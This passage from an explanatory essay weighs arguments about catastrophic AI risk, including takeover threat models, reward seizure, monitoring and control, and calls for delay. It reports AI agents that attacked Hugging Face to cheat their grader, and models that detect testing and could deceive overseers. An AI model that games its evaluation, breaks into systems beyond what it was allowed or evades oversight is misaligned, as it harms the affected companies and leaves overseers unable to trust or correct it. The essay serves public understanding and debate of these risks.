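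## What the claim does in arguments about catastrophic risk

Some people reacted to the Riemann proof by changing their forecasts, and others by warning that AI might soon kill everyone. The warning starts from the same premise as Tegmark's hope for science, that human intelligence isn't the highest nature allows. In his 2017 interview with Massive, Tegmark used the iceberg claim to argue that AI could help people flourish. Later in the interview, he said there was "a very real risk" that AI would be the worst thing ever to happen to humanity.

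### From the iceberg to catastrophe

The argument for catastrophic risk makes five claims, and each depends on a different kind of evidence.

| Claim | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Human intelligence is not the highest that nature allows. | The argument from physics |
| People will build a system far above the human level. | The iceberg claim, forecasts, and what companies and governments decide |
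| That system could outdo people at science and technology. | How far its skills carry over between fields, and how much experiments slow it down |
| This would give it power. | What equipment and computers it can reach, and how well people defend them |
| Its aims would conflict with ours, and nobody could correct them in time. | How developers train it and how it behaves |

If all five are true, the result could be catastrophic. Physics supports only the first.

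A machine might be dangerous without being able to solve mysteries that are cognitively closed to humans. Solving those would require concepts that people can't form, but a machine might be dangerous if it were only better than people at something familiar, such as breaking into computers, and ran in enough copies. Someone who doubts that machines will ever explain consciousness can therefore still consistently fear them.

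Tegmark defines intelligence as the ability to accomplish complex goals, without specifying which goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is a version of this point. It holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. A highly intelligent machine could therefore have harmful goals, though the thesis doesn't imply that it probably would.

The argument that AI agents, systems that act to achieve goals, are likely to end up with the wrong goals is based on how developers train them. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe three ways this could happen. Developers may describe the goal badly, so that the agent follows their words without doing what they intended. The agent may learn a different goal that happens to produce the same behaviour in training but different behaviour afterwards. Or it may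 seize control of the mechanism that rewards it, and then resist anyone who tries to take it back. They cite a mathematical result that seizing control in this way, where feasible, earns the most reward. The result applies to a system that maximises reward, and it isn't clear that today's models do.

Recent incidents provide more direct evidence. Mother Jones' *Anthropic staffers sound the alarm—again—on AI catatrophe* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave its agents cybersecurity problems, some of them impossible. The agents looked for ways to cheat, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly to learn how to fool the system that marked their answers. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes the recent incidents as agents coordinating towards goals nobody had specified. The attack shows that agents can do serious harm while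 pursuing an ordinary task, but not that they wanted power for its own sake.

### How certain the danger is

In *Max Tegmark on how a ‘put-up-or-shut-up’ resolution led him to work* (Wiblin and Harris, 2022), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, Tegmark said that a reasonable chance of disaster is enough to justify working on safety. He has never claimed that disaster is certain, and he complained that people often confuse "something bad might happen" with "something bad is guaranteed to happen". He pointed out that physics, his own field, gave the world lasers and computers as well as 13,000 hydrogen bombs.

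His language has become darker since then. In October 2026 he called superintelligence a new species, according to InternetUA's *Надрозумний ШІ може стати новим видом, який витіснить людей із ролі головних* (2026). He said people keep horses because they find them useful or pleasant, but kill ants that get in the way. In his example, robots want to cover California with data centres and the residents are in the way, as the ants were, though the robots don't hate anyone.

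Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a much stronger claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that companies grow AI systems by training them instead of designing them, so nobody chooses or fully understands what a system ends up wanting. By comparison, evolution favoured ancestors who liked the taste of energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories. *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, part of the book's online supplement, summarises the argument in a sentence: people keep making smarter computers that they don't control, and a very smart one out of control would kill us.

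McLauchlan's (2025) New Zealand Listener review, *Book of the Day*, summarises the argument that people would lose to a more intelligent machine. Transistors switch billions of times a second and neurons fire at most a few hundred times, so a week for us would be like a century for the machine, which could also run millions of copies of itself. The speed comparison is weak, because a language model needs billions of operations to produce a single word. Today's models write faster than people, but not about 5,000 times faster, as the comparison implies. The point about copies is stronger, since companies already run many copies of the same model.

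Yudkowsky and Soares don't think intelligence has to be dangerous. They expect that people could in principle learn to give a superintelligence safe aims. But they think humanity is nowhere near doing so, and therefore want to stop the race to build one.

The "everyone" in their title is justified only if every claim in the table is close to certain. If the first claim is certain and each of the other four has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true is 41 per cent. At 50 per cent each, it is about 6 per cent. These figures are too low to justify the title, but they do justify Tegmark's "might", since few people would board an aircraft with a 6 per cent chance of crashing.

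### The Riemann hypothesis as a warning sign

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined an AI agent whose only goal is to find out whether the Riemann hypothesis is true. As Understanding AI recounts, the agent turns the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged to compute as much as possible.

The agent reaches this plan by reasonable steps. More computing power improves its chance of settling the question, and more matter and energy provide more computing power. People are made of matter it could use, and they might switch it off before it answers the question. Its goal gives no value to anything but the answer, so it has no reason to spare them. Even after finding a proof, it could use more computers to check it for mistakes. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on AI credits Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, with an earlier version of this scenario.

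When Claude and Alpöge proved the hypothesis, nothing like this happened. That counts against the idea that any capable system given a hard problem will take all the resources it can. But Bostrom was describing an agent with one goal and no limits, and nobody has tested what such an agent would do. The attack on Hugging Face resembles his example more closely, because the agents took outside resources to do better at a task.

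Yudkowsky thinks the proof is itself a warning. In a post quoted by Mowshowitz, he says that over three decades people named the Riemann hypothesis in advance as the "coal mine canary" for dangerously advanced AI. Until November, a sceptic could say that AI was solving only the famous problems that happened to be easy for it, but that objection doesn't apply to a problem chosen beforehand.

Bostrom's example doesn't support the claim about a canary. He chose the Riemann hypothesis because it sounds like a harmless goal, and didn't say that a proof would be a sign of danger. A test named in advance also has to measure the right thing. For decades many people regarded chess as a test of real intelligence, but the computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 could only play chess. Claude is a better candidate for a warning sign, since the same family of models also writes software and designs proteins.

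Yudkowsky also compares the proof to a company announcing that it has made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15 per cent. Weapons use about 90 per cent, but most of the effort goes into the early stages, so a plant that has reached 15 per cent has done nearly nine-tenths of the work. If AI is in a similar position, we are very close to something deadly. Physicists can calculate how much enrichment remains, but nobody can calculate the equivalent for AI, so the comparison assumes the point in dispute.

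His critics reply that the skill may not spread far beyond problems that a computer can check. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* ranks the sciences from deductive to inductive, and expects AI to struggle more with those that depend more on experiments. It cites the example of an OpenAI researcher who used 400 million tokens without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failed attempt proves little, especially on a problem where physicists may also lack data.

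Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, argues in Business Today's *'Superintelligence is...': Meta AI chief says atomic bomb discovery is 'homework problem'* that AI mastered a hard school mathematics competition in late 2024 and had nearly solved coding within two years. Now that it has proved the Riemann hypothesis, he expects other fields to follow, including AI research, which he considers less demanding. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, quotes him as saying that the remaining gaps are "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

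Computers can test code too, so Wang's precedent shows only that skill at one kind of checkable problem led to skill at another. Experimentation is a large gap in medicine, where it can take most of the time. Wang's argument works best for the parts of AI research that a computer can test, which is the case Yudkowsky worries about.

### Intelligence and power

*AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, objects that even a machine that outdid every scientist would not automatically control anything. It distinguishes intelligence from power, defined as the ability to change one's environment, and argues that power is what matters for safety. People today have roughly the same brains as people thousands of years ago, but far more power, because they have better knowledge and tools. AI is one of those tools, so the fair comparison is between an AI system and people who also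 have AI.

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, we can make AI safer without making it less intelligent. A company can give a system only the permissions it needs, monitor what it does, and require a person to approve important actions. In reply to Bostrom's thought experiment, they argue that a system that took instructions so literally would fail at small tasks long before anyone trusted it with large ones.

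The best reply is that a system might take power that nobody gave it. OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face's computers without permission. Testing a system on small tasks also helps less if it knows it is being tested. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, warned that models increasingly know when they are being tested, according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). An unnamed researcher at a leading AI company told Axios that models much more intelligent than us could deceive us successfully, and that many safeguards would then stop working, according to OhmyNews' *인류 지능 넘어선 AI, 우리는 '사육장의 소' 신세 될까*.

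Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a break-in is a failure of ordinary security, and that defenders can use AI too. Both points are true, but their case then depends on defences improving as quickly as attacks. In February 2026, Bengio told Transformer that AI's usefulness to hackers had grown far faster than people's ability to detect and block its use in cyberattacks.

### Whether science needs superintelligence

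If superintelligence is dangerous, one option is to do the science without it, as Tegmark now recommends. In a 2024 talk reported in Nextgov's *‘Team Human’ vs. AI* (2024), he said that "tool AI" could help cure diseases and address climate change, and called artificial general intelligence "unnecessary, undesirable and preventable".

His own research group has tried to make AI safer for science by training a network that works but that nobody understands, then extracting what it has learned in a form people can check. Wiblin and Harris report that the group's program took an hour to recover Johannes Kepler's discovery that planets move in ellipses, while Kepler spent four years on the data. But the program's users had already chosen the measurements and knew that a short formula existed, and there may be no short formula for the cause of a disease.

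The physicist Anthony Aguirre develops the idea in most detail. In his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025), he wants governments to prevent the development of AGI and superintelligence. He would allow a system to have one of three properties (autonomy, generality and high capability), or two with great care, but not all three. In the chapter on tools, *Engineering the future*, he admits that cures will take longer without AGI and calls this "a real cost", but he thinks people equipped with AI tools should try to find them first.

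AlphaFold fits Aguirre's scheme, because it is superhuman at one task and does nothing else. The Riemann proof fits less well, because although a person guided Claude, it is a general model and worked out much of the argument itself. No narrow tool has done anything comparable in mathematics. Mathematicians would therefore lose more by giving up such systems than Aguirre could have known in early 2025. Biologists might lose less, since better reasoning can't remove the wait for a clinical trial.

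Using AI tools instead of agents could still lead to the same danger. In a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler argued that the most direct route to an intelligence explosion is to automate research and development, and that this doesn't require AGI agents. This is reassuring for anyone who wants fast science without giving a machine its own goals, but it also means that banning only agents would not stop AI from improving quickly.

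Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that separates understanding from acting and never receives a reward for changing anything. Its world model produces theories that could explain the data, and its inference machine uses those theories to estimate the probability that an answer is true.

Such a system could still help to design experiments. Suppose two theories are equally likely, and an experiment has a 90 per cent chance of a positive result if one is true and a 10 per cent chance if the other is. Either result would make one theory 90 per cent likely. If the chance of a positive result were the same under both theories, the result would not help people tell which is true. The system can calculate how well each of thousands of possible experiments would distinguish between the theories, and people can decide which to run.

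LawZero, Bengio's non-profit organisation, has since worked on a mathematical safety case. *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes training that distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", and that never rewards an answer for its effects on the world. To cause serious harm, the system would have to be dishonest in a coordinated way across many separate answers, and LawZero argues that this training does not push it towards such dishonesty. The argument holds only under stated conditions, and the announcement reports no working system as capable as the leading models.

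People could also turn a predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking it which action would be most likely to achieve a goal and carrying out the answer. LawZero's design includes a guardrail that withholds answers it rates as too risky, so safety would depend on the guardrail as well as on honest predictions. Bengio also wants to use Scientist AI to monitor other companies' agents. TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans* quotes him as saying that the monitor must be at least as smart as the agent it watches. LawZero started with about $30 million, so it would need far more money to keep up with those agents.

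According to HotNews' *Cel mai citat cercetător din lume*, Bengio was much more hopeful in January than before because he had become very confident that people could build AI without hidden goals. By September he was saying "We're losing control", in Digital Journal's *'We're losing control,' AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio tells AFP* (2026). These views are consistent, since a safer design doesn't help if companies build something else.

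### Whether to wait

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark co-founded, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be developed safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports developing it. Bengio and Hinton were among the first to sign.

Critics object that scientists can't agree on the safety of something nobody has built. Supporters can reply that drug companies also have to provide evidence before selling a drug, and that they collect it in small, controlled steps. A more practical problem is deciding where to stop, because the signatories define superintelligence as AI that far outperforms people at nearly every cognitive task. A system could prove the Riemann hypothesis and attack other companies' computers without meeting that definition.

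People who run AI companies give a serious reason not to wait. If Amodei's prediction about faster progress in biology is right, any delay would leave some people to die of diseases that AI could have cured. This matters to him personally because his father died of an illness that doctors learned to treat much more successfully a few years later.

About 60 million people die each year. Suppose a year's delay in developing AI led to 10 million more deaths. With about 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths among them than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for delay. If AI could give people many extra decades of life, delay would do more harm than this count of deaths suggests.

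Aguirre argues that if people wait until AGI is safe, almost everyone will still receive its benefits. That holds for a short wait, but about 600 million people would die during a ten-year wait. The companies' best reply is that a delay might not reduce the risk, because careful developers would stop and careless ones would catch up. If a year's delay lowered the risk by only 0.01 percentage points, it would save about 820,000 lives on average, far fewer than 10 million. Both sides therefore need evidence about what people would do with the extra time.

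The two sides have moved closer. Mother Jones reports that in July 2026 many industry leaders called for government action and international cooperation to manage the pace of AI. After the Riemann proof, Wang said the path to uncontrolled superintelligence was "not inevitable". He also relayed Mark Zuckerberg's call for all companies to use most of their computing power to serve customers instead of improving AI with AI, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). Some politicians want to go further. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* quotes Congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, who wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

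### Discoveries that are dangerous in themselves

A machine with no aims of its own could still discover something disastrous. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most are white (helpful technologies) or grey (those with mixed effects). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb at home from cheap materials. Physicists didn't know in advance that this was impossible, so people were partly lucky that it was.

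This problem applies to narrow tools and to Scientist AI as much as to agents. An honest answer to a question about viruses could help someone make a weapon, and the 2026 safety report found that AI's scientific abilities had already increased the threat of new biological weapons. Faster research would also produce more defences, such as vaccines, but an attacker may need to succeed only once, and a vaccine has to be tested and manufactured before it protects anyone.

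Mathematical discoveries could be dangerous sooner. Much of the encryption on the internet is secure only because nobody knows a fast way to find the prime factors of a very large number. Someone who stole a fast factoring method could use it almost at once, whereas the Soviet Union still needed four years to build an atomic bomb after its spies obtained details of the American one. According to The Algorithmic Bridge's *You Won’t Have Access to the AI Frontier for Much Longer*, Scott Aaronson says he has specific information that AI companies are holding back major, though harmless, results in cryptography. He also takes seriously unconfirmed rumours of dangerous ones.

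Aguirre wants strict limits on what companies can release to the public, similar to the limits on details of nuclear weapons. That conflicts with the mathematicians' request that AI companies publish their results promptly. The limits would also leave a few companies with knowledge they could use to get into other people's bank accounts and medical records. Bostrom's more drastic options are far more effective policing and global governance. These carry a similar danger, because a government strong enough to stop every misuse could also oppress everyone.

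Researchers who find a software flaw usually compromise between secrecy and disclosure by telling the maker privately and publishing after a fixed period, often 90 days. Replacing encryption across the world would take years, so an AI company that broke it would have to keep its method secret much longer and hope that no other company's model found it in the meantime.
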